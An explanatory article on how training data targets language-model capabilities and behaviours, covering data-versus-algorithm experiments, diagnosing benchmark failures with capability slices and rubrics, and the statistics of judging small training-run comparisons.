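# Targeting AI capabilities and behaviours with training data, and measuring the effect

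## How training data shapes a model, and how much it matters

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns to do this from training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code, worked solutions, conversations and, increasingly, automatically marked practice tasks. Before training, the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, contain no information about language. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions fit the data.

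When a model fails at something, or does something its developers dislike, they can try a data intervention, which is a deliberate change to the training data meant to change a stated capability or behaviour. They might add, remove, reweight or rewrite some of the data. They can also improve the learning algorithm or use more computation, and people in the field disagree about how much each of the three has contributed to recent progress.

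### Learning by prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the penalty for how little probability it gave to the token that did come. For a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

With base-2 logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits on that token. If it gives the token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits. Perplexity expresses the average loss in another form. An average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers often divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and report bits per byte.

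Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The algorithm takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. A page that names Canberra as the capital of Australia makes "Canberra" a little more probable after similar words, and a million pages of algebra make valid algebraic steps more probable. Predicting a false sentence lowers the loss just as predicting a true one does, so the choice of text matters a good deal.

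Training on a very large text collection produces a base model. It will continue any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with five more, because many pages that contain a question contain a list of them.

### One item of data at each stage

The first and longest stage is pretraining, which uses material that already existed. Common Crawl, a project that has archived the web since 2007, now holds about 10 petabytes. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts its share of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 60%. In midtraining, developers lower the learning rate and train the model on a smaller mix of data chosen to improve particular skills. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. A single topic, shop discounts, can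 illustrate the data used at each stage.

| Stage | One item of data | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page about how shops set discounts | Makes each token on the page more probable |
| Midtraining | A textbook-style passage of discount problems with solutions | The same, in a smaller and more selective mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning | "A coat costs £80 after 20% off. What did it cost before?" and a worked answer that ends in £100 | Makes the answer more probable after the question |
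| Preference training | The same question with two answers, a preferred one that reaches £100 and a rejected one that reaches £96 | Makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | The same question and a checker that accepts only 100 | Lets the model try many times, then makes the successful attempts more probable |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it learns from, so the developer doesn't have to supply example answers, only problems and a way to grade the answers. Hall says that pretraining consumes documents while post-training consumes tasks. A task for a model that acts on a computer needs an environment to act in, an intent, some tools and a grader.

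### Capabilities, behaviours and the working loop

A capability is what a model can do, and a behaviour is what it tends to do. Any current assistant can write "I don't know", but how often it does so when it lacks the answer is a behaviour. An evaluator measures a capability by giving the model a fair chance to succeed and checking whether it does, and measures a behaviour by counting how often it occurs across many ordinary situations.

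Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A model can score badly because it lacks a skill, such as working back from a sale price to the original price, or because it has the skill but tends to answer before finishing the calculation. These problems call for different training data, so it is worth finding out which one the model has before writing any.

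Developers repeatedly evaluate a model, diagnose its failures, change the training data, train again and re-evaluate. Suppose a model does badly on a benchmark of word problems. A developer reads the wrong answers and finds that most come from questions that give the final price and ask for the original. The developer collects a few thousand problems of that kind, trains one copy of the model with them and one without, and compares the two. The target measure is the benchmark score, which the new problems should raise. The developer also needs a held-out evaluation, which was not used to choose, write or tune the data, because problems written with one benchmark in mind may improve the score on that benchmark and little else.

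Some companies now describe model development as a whole as hill climbing, a search that takes small steps and keeps those that raise a score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, calls the company's process a "hill-climbing machine". This process improves a model only if the score measures the right thing.

### An experiment that separates data from algorithms

Forecasters usually split AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything else. Beren Millidge objected to this label in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that a large part of the remainder is better data. Millidge acknowledged that this was a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence.

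Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds a reason to take the idea seriously. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain.

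In September 2026 two researchers published a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text collection and one openly published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from much larger crawls and was filtered much more heavily. The researchers trained a small model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and collection, using 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the standard measure of computation) per model. They also trained models with amounts of compute from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs to measure how scores rise with compute.

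The researchers scored the models on OLMES, a bundle of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. They expressed the results as compute multipliers, which are how many times more computation the baseline needs to reach the same score. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of improvements in data gave a multiplier of 12.0x, and six years of improvements in recipes gave 3.7x.

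The effects of recipe and corpus on scores were also nearly additive. A formula with one term for each explained 88% of the variance, so a good corpus helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. People who work on data can therefore test a dataset without waiting for the next architecture. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap. Changing recipe and corpus together brought a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, compared with the 44x that would result from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x.

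Such numbers can depend heavily on the benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, which mixes web text with patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and code, did much worse than models trained on the older and far smaller OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to the test, since patents and code may do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the corpora differently.

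### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers noted several limits to their result. Their models were tiny, and larger models may need less filtering. The corpora were mostly different selections from the same web crawls, so the result doesn't cover synthetic text or newly collected material. Their main caution was that the comparison undervalues improvements in model recipes. Much of the model work of those years went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory across thousands of chips, and the benefits of that work barely show up at 10^19 FLOPs.

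Evidence that algorithmic gains change with scale strengthens this caution. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI discusses, compares the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOPs and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOPs, the total algorithmic gain exceeds 20,000x. Most of it comes from the move to the Transformer and the later discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text for the same compute. The 20,000x figure deserves little trust because the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

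Still, the 2019–2025 comparison could not capture either of those changes, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the researchers gave every recipe its best balance of model size and text. The 3.7x therefore measures the contribution of algorithms without their two largest improvements.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted regressions to 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. Below the frontier, developers' own techniques and shared progress mattered much more. It is hard to isolate the effect of compute with such regressions, because developers who use more compute usually also train on more text and employ more people to prepare it.

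*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* analyses thousands of publicly released models. For most tasks, the best score achievable with a given compute budget has stayed stable over time, with mathematical reasoning the notable exception. Two teams with the same budget can still get very different scores because what they do after pretraining varies so much. This evidence suggests that compute limits how well a model can score, and that later training, including the data used, determines how close it gets to that limit.

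### Reinforcement learning and the dispute over loss

The experiment also covers only pretraining, and many of the gains since 2024 came after pretraining. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from post-training alone.

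Better numbers emerged in late 2026 from an argument about whether AI companies should agree on limits to pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for loss as the central measure of progress. In Pachocki's view, the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

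Kaplan's figures, reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), show that models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) rose from 130 to 133 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from differing test configurations, which may account for a point or two but hardly for the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

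Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Faisal describes this as far below outside estimates, which is a problem for any analysis that uses such estimates to attribute gains to compute. Kaplan attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Millidge complained about this phrase, and the figure doesn't show how much of that progress came from data.

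Pretraining also still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses OpenAI published for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before then. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) interprets the same curve as showing that OpenAI made almost no pretraining progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and a great deal since. The test text was a small sample from OpenAI's own code, so the exact slope is uncertain. A lower loss could also come from better data, a better architecture or a larger training run.

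Gains from reinforcement learning are partly gains from data, because the method needs problems and graders that somebody has to build. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain comes from the tasks and how much from the algorithms that learn from them. Epoch AI found too little public information on post-training compute even to estimate the overall trend. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore a good reason to look at the data first when a small pretrained model does badly, but it is weak evidence about a frontier model, whose training may take millions of times more compute and end with months of reinforcement learning.

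## Turning a failed evaluation into a request for data

A developer whose model scores poorly on a benchmark still has to work out what data to ask for. Even a model that has the skill can lose marks because the prompt was unfamiliar, because it hit a length limit, or because the scoring program could not find the answer in its output. More text on the benchmark's subject may not fix these failures.

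Three researchers at Baidu, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, write the score as:

score = M(questions, prompt, decoding, scoring rule, model) + noise

M is the evaluation procedure, and decoding means the settings that turn the model's probabilities into text. Training data affects only the model term.

The questions in a benchmark also test a mixture of skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke down the results of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model got 75.1% on problems about combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on problems that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Requesting "more mathematics" would mean spending much of the budget on kinds of problems the model already handles fairly well.

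### Capability slices

Li and colleagues group evaluation items into "capability slices", a unit between the benchmark and the single question. The items in a slice share conditions on four dimensions, whichever benchmark they come from. Li and colleagues built the slices by having two language models label items from sixteen benchmarks and having people settle the disagreements. The table applies the labels to the coat problem from the previous section (£80 after 20% off, find the original price).

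| Dimension | What it records | The coat problem | Matching feature of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background condition | The information the model has to work from | Mathematics, in English, with no accompanying passage | Same subject and form, with information spread over a similar span |
| Task type | The task itself | Arithmetic word problem | None |
| Solving operation | The steps that lead to the answer | Forming an equation, arithmetic | Text that shows similar steps, such as worked formulas |
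| Output constraint | The form of the answer and the scoring rule | One number, compared numerically | None |

A model that fails consistently across a slice of an evaluation probably has a real weakness there, whereas a single wrong answer may be bad luck. The last column describes the kind of text that could address the weakness. For example, if the model fails when combining evidence from across a long passage, the developer can look for documents whose meaning depends on connecting distant parts, give them more weight in training, or write new ones.

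Two rows have no match because a web page contains neither a task nor a place for an answer. Fixing a failure in either row requires question-and-answer examples or a change outside the data. Li and colleagues present the mapping as a source of hypotheses and tested only the part that selects question-and-answer data. Nobody has yet shown that choosing web documents this way works.

### A reasoning failure that was a failure to stop

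In their first case, Li and colleagues continued pretraining a partly trained model on 200 billion tokens, of which 50% were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores improved on fifteen of sixteen benchmarks, but the score on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14, a relative drop of 46.82%. The new mixture appeared to have damaged the model's reasoning, and the natural response would have been to request more reasoning data.

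The researchers split BBH by output constraint and found that scores had fallen for every type of answer. Even on questions where the model only had to choose one option, accuracy had dropped from 47.48% to 21.18%. This was odd, so they read the outputs. For 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, they compared the raw response with the text that the scoring software had extracted from it. The extracted text should be a few characters long, but the median was 3 characters for the original model and 96 for the new one, and a tenth of the new model's extracts exceeded 1,900 characters. The new model often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. In about 60% of the cases with extra text, that text began with the marker that opens a web document in the training data.

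| On the 5,545 questions | Original model | After continued pretraining | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Scorer accepts it when it does | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Accuracy (the product of the two) | 50.3% | 25.9% | 69.1% |

On these questions, then, continued pretraining had raised the share of correct answers by 19 points while the score fell by 24.

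The cause was in the training code. The end-of-sequence tokens that mark the boundaries between documents were all present and in the right places, but the code masked their loss, leaving them out of the penalty the model learns from. Over those 200 billion tokens of training, the model had them in its context but was never trained to produce them. Li and colleagues repeated the run, changing only the mask, and the new model scored 66.44 on BBH.

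The repair left the share of correct answers almost unchanged but meant they were accepted again, which is strong evidence that the problem was with stopping. The score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, also rose from 32.32 to 42.07 with the repair. It had improved during the faulty run too, so it gave no reason to look for a bug.

Slicing the results helped find the problem, but it could not single out a cause because every group had got worse. Reading a few dozen responses beside their extracts would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

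### Weak mathematics and targeted sampling

The other case used a different checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through training), and this time the remedy was data. This checkpoint scored 41.92 on MATH but close to zero on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. AIME has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.

Li and colleagues looked for the model's weakness using 9,304 problems from three easier benchmarks: GSM8K, MathQA and MATH. The model solved 74% of the problems that needed only arithmetic, but 49% of all problems that involved arithmetic. Accuracy fell to about 24% when a problem also required constraint tracking, which means keeping track of several conditions at once. It fell much less, by a relative 6.8%, when a problem also required recalling a fact. The researchers concluded that the model was much better at the separate steps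 than at combining them.

They then gave a weakness score to each combination F of one, two or three operations, where n is the number of problems that contain it:

weakness(F) = log(1 + n) × √(n / (n + 50)) × (A_raw + A_pair + A_comp)

A_raw is the error rate on F minus the overall error rate. For pairs, A_pair is the relative drop in accuracy on one operation when the other is added. For triples, A_comp measures how much worse the triple is than the sum of its pairwise drops would predict. For counting combined with equation formulation and comparison, that excess was 42.7 percentage points. Negative values count as zero, and the factors in front reduce the scores of combinations with few problems. Anyone reusing the formula should first convert the terms to the same units, because as printed A_raw is a fraction and the other two are percentages.

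The new data came from a pool of 15 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics questions and answers, labelled with the same operations. The researchers gave each example the weakness score of one combination it contained, with triples taking precedence over pairs. They then trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, 10 billion of which came from the pool. The only difference was that examples with higher scores were more likely to be drawn for one copy, while the draw for the other ignored the scores.

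| Test | Before | Untargeted data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, Pass@128 | 6.67 (2 of 30) | 6.67 (2 of 30) | 26.67 (8 of 30) |
| AIME 2026, Pass@128 | 0 (0 of 30) | 6.67 (2 of 30) | 26.67 (8 of 30) |
| AIME 2025, Pass@1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026, Pass@1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| MATH500, Pass@128 | 76.00 | 77.20 | 81.00 |
| MATH | 41.92 | 42.48 | 42.82 |
| GSM8K | 69.67 | 69.90 | 68.61 |

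The targeted model's headline rise on AIME 2026, from 0 to 26.67, is measured against the model before any further training. The untargeted copy is the fairer comparison, and the targeted model solved six more problems than that copy on each exam.

### What eight problems out of thirty can show

Pass@128 gives the model 128 independent attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model gets right in 1% of attempts therefore has a 72% chance of being counted as solved at k = 128.

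Each exam has 30 problems, and 128 attempts at each give 3,840 answers. The Pass@1 figures correspond to 2 correct answers from the untargeted model and 28 from the targeted one on AIME 2025, and to 3 and 18 on AIME 2026. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would give about 4 correct answers per exam and solve an average of 3.6 problems at least once. The untargeted model therefore did no better than random guessing, while the targeted model did clearly better, though more than 99% of its answers were wrong.

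*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness. It argues that Pass@k counts lucky guesses as ability when answers are numerical and the model gets enough attempts. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an ordinary model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ instead, which is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts succeed. On AIME 2025, the targeted model's 28 correct answers cover eight problems, so no problem can have more than 21 correct answers, or 16% of its attempts. The model would therefore score zero at τ = 0.2.

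Researchers disagree about how large k should be. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, to limit credit for lucky answers. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses 128 on AIME because, with a small set of very hard problems, it takes many attempts to show what a method can solve. At k = 32 the targeted model still led on AIME 2025 by 13.44 to 1.67, so the choice of k does not decide the comparison here.

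Thirty problems is also a small sample. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would show a gap at least as wide as 2 against 8 on one exam about 8% of the time. Pooling both exams, for 4 against 16 out of 60, lowers this to about 0.6%. The calculation leaves out differences between training runs, and Li and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset. Scores also vary considerably without retraining. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an unchanged small model's Pass@8 score on AIME 2026 went from 53.3 to 66.7, a difference of four problems, when only the random seed of the evaluation changed.

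The gain is probably real, but the explanation for it is less well supported. If the diagnosis were right, the targeted combinations should have improved more than everything else. On the three easier benchmarks, accuracy on the pairs with the highest weakness scores rose by an average of 0.16 points over the untargeted model, and on the triples by 0.19. Accuracy on constraint tracking, the single operation with the highest weakness score, fell by 0.2. Li and colleagues point instead to MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, where Pass@128 rose by 3.59 points on the pairs and 4.47 on the triples. But Pass@128 on all of MATH500 rose by 3.80, so the targeted combinations improved about as much as the benchmark overall.

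A simpler explanation is that problems with many operation labels are long and hard, and that the weighting picked out long, hard training examples. Training a third copy of the model on the hardest examples in the pool, regardless of their operations, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The result may still be useful for later reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reinforce. A model with 28 successes gives it more to reinforce than a model with 2. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

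### CRAFT and weaknesses inside an answer

Slices group whole questions, but a long professional answer can be right in one respect and wrong in another, which a single mark hides. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method from the data company Scale AI, starts from rubrics instead. A rubric lists requirements for an answer, such as citing the controlling statute, and a grader can pass or fail each one separately. The rubrics came from PRBench, which has 20,443 such requirements across 1,161 finance and legal prompts.

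CRAFT has a language model restate each requirement as a short description of the capability behind it. It groups similar descriptions, then groups the groups, until they form a tree with six levels. The model under diagnosis answers every prompt, and a judge model marks whether each requirement was met. Each node's score is the pass rate of the requirements beneath it. CRAFT then selects nodes with low pass rates and more than 30 requirements, starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it until it has enough nodes. Selecting a node excludes those above and below it, so the list doesn't include both a broad weakness and its subdivisions. For each selected node, a generator writes 40 new prompts and a teacher model answers them.

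Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models separately on three sets of about 1,000 examples. The sets came from CRAFT, EvalTree (which builds a similar tree out of whole prompts), and random prompts in the same field. They tested the fine-tuned models on 13 held-out benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, classification and numerical questions.

| Average score | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
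|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Legal, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Legal, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Legal, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT has the highest average in seven of the eight rows. Two of the finance gains are large, and most of the other margins are small. The study's error bars show variation across repeated samples from one trained model, not across repeated training runs. For Qwen3-4B on legal tasks, CRAFT scores 53.0 in the main results but 50.4 in a separate comparison of ways to select nodes. That 2.6-point difference is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree.

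The averages also obscure losses on individual benchmarks. In finance, Qwen3-8B scored about 10 points higher than with random data on classifying the sentiment of financial text, but 9 points lower on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings.

Gupta and colleagues ranked three ways of choosing data but gave no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show that any of the three improved the model. They also didn't rerun the rubrics after fine-tuning to see whether the diagnosed weaknesses had shrunk. Zeng and colleagues included the starting model when they tested EvalTree. On MATH, training on data aimed at the model's diagnosed weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on data written for general mathematical ability, averaged over five seeds.

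### Checks to make before asking for data

Most of these checks cost far less than a training run, and the BBH case shows how expensive it can be to skip them.

1. Read the raw responses beside the text that the scorer extracted, and sort the failures into format errors and reasoning errors. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a workable procedure for MATH500. A language model makes the first classification. A format error then counts only if the extracted answer matches once units are removed, or if the correct answer appears in the last 400 characters of the response. The researchers also read every supposed format error in their main comparison and found three that were really unfinished solutions. Chat-formatting tokens picked up in training can break answer extraction too.

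2. If the format is at fault, ask for format data, which is a much smaller request. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model that reasoned in Greek as intended but on 70% of questions never wrote the answer line the scorer was looking for. Training examples aimed at that line cut the figure to 26%.

3. Run the evaluation again with other reasonable prompts, a higher length limit and the decoding settings that suit the model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8. If a score recovers under fair settings, the model had the skill all along.

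4. Look for a training bug, above all when one benchmark collapses while its neighbours improve. The places to look include the loss mask, the document boundaries and anything else that changed since the last good checkpoint. To confirm a suspect, repeat the run with that one thing changed and the data left alone.

5. Ask whether the evaluation rewards the right answer. Using EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, Zeng and colleagues found a group of prompts on which GPT-4 ranked well below the much weaker Alpaca 13B. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters had preferred the models that complied. Training data that "fixed" this weakness would have made GPT-4 worse.

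6. Test the weak slice again on fresh questions. With 30 independent items and a true pass rate of 50%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 9 points in either direction, so the worst of several hundred slices will include some that were merely unlucky. If the weakness persists, the request for data can name the slice, attach the failed answers, and state in advance which scores should rise and which should stay where they are.

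## Measuring what a dataset does with small training runs

The surest test of candidate data would be to train the full model twice, with and without it. Doing this for every idea would cost far too much with a large model, so developers train a small model from scratch or briefly continue training an existing checkpoint. With either method, they can easily attribute a gain to the data when something else caused it.

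### A comparison that isolates the data

Suppose the developer from the first section has written a few thousand problems that give a sale price and ask for the original. A checkpoint scores 46% on a test of 1,000 word problems. After more training on a mix that includes the new problems, it scores 52%, an apparent gain of 6 points. But the mix also contained a lot of other text, and the learning rate probably fell towards the end of the run, which tends to raise scores whatever the training data. So the developer trains a second copy from the same checkpoint, for the same number of tokens, with ordinary web text in place of the new problems. This control scores 50%, so the best estimate of the new problems' effect is 2 points.

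The control also determines what the developer can claim. If the problems beat web text, the developer can conclude that they are more useful than web text, but not that they are better than other mathematics data. Li and colleagues used a stricter control in their AIME experiment by training a copy on untargeted problems from the same pool. Everything else should match, including the learning-rate schedule, the rest of the mix and the evaluation settings.

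A dataset's effect can depend on the starting model. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had twelve systems turn the same finance books into questions and answers. They fine-tuned two base models on Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and responses, with and without each system's output. On Llama-3.1-8B, all twelve datasets raised the average finance score, from 15.1 to between 27.4 and 36.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, ten of the twelve lowered it from 57.8, in one case to 41.9. Llama's score without the finance data was so low that some of its gain may have come from learning how to answer at all. Each system also chose how much data to write, so the amount of training probably differed along with the content.

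Other data in the mix can also interfere with the measurement. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They kept question-and-answer data out of the pretraining mix, partly because it moves benchmark scores so much that it can obscure the effects of other sources.

### How large a gain has to be

The developer's 2-point gain could still be luck. If a model has a true success rate p on questions of this kind, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, that is 1.6 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. A 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points, so the data could have done some harm.

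This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and the ones that were hard for one were mostly hard for the other. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the gap. Let b be the number that only the new model got right and c the number that only the control got right. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

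√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The same 2-point gain can then be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how often the models disagree. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if neither model were better.

| Only the new model right | Only the control right | Standard error | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 240 | 2.2 points | 40% |
| 130 | 110 | 1.5 points | 22% |
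| 60 | 40 | 1.0 point | 6% |

The first row shows what two unrelated models would produce, but two copies of one checkpoint usually agree much more. Pairing requires only that the developer save the result for every question, not just the total.

Pairing helps the developer judge whether these two models differ. It is harder to judge whether the two datasets differ in their effect, because a second run on the same data would give a different model. The random seed sets the order of the training data and, for a model trained from scratch, the initial parameters. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a billion parameters three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points of accuracy on most tasks.

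With that much variation, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points from the seeds alone, which only more runs can reduce, not more questions. With k runs on each dataset and a standard deviation of s between runs, the seed part of the error is s√(2/k), so three runs per dataset bring it down to 1.6 points and eight bring it down to 1. Short runs from a shared checkpoint may vary less because they begin with the same parameters, but the developer has to measure this. A developer who tests twenty datasets and keeps the best should train on the winning dataset again with new seeds, because the top score of twenty almost certainly includes some luck.

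Score changes between checkpoints late in a single run can show which benchmarks are noisy, without any extra training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten models that differed only in initialization and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more across initializations (R² = 0.82) and across data orders (R² = 0.86). The correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equal in size, so checkpoint variation is a poor substitute for training with several seeds when a decision is close.

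### Why small models need a different measure

A small model often can't do the task at all, so it gets the same score whether its training data is good or bad. That score may be about 25% on four-option questions, the same as guessing, and about zero on programming problems.

Bits per byte avoids much of this if the evaluator gives the model the question and measures the loss on the reference answer alone. Suppose that better data raises the probability of a 20-byte answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still almost never write that answer, so its accuracy stays at zero, but its bits per byte fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

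Heineman and colleagues, who also work at Ai2, developed a way to check whether such a change of measure helps. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. They also measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that are ranked in the same order with small models as with larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy fairly well (R² = 0.63), but neither signal nor noise predicted it alone.

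The table compares each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte. The ratios are for models with a billion parameters. Decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict how billion-parameter models rank.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
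| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The 90% decision accuracy in the mathematics rows shows only that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, because both are scored with the same measure. Magnusson and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting larger models' accuracy from the probability that small models gave to correct answers. This raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to about 80% on two coding benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks, predictions stayed near chance, and passed 80% only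 when the researchers predicted the larger models' probability of correct answers instead of their accuracy. Models with a billion parameters trained on general text are probably too weak at mathematics for their accuracy to rank datasets.

Bits per byte also measures how well a model predicts one particular wording of the answer. New data written in the style of the reference answers could lower it without teaching the skill, so a developer who has written such data should confirm the result by measuring accuracy on a model large enough to answer some questions correctly.

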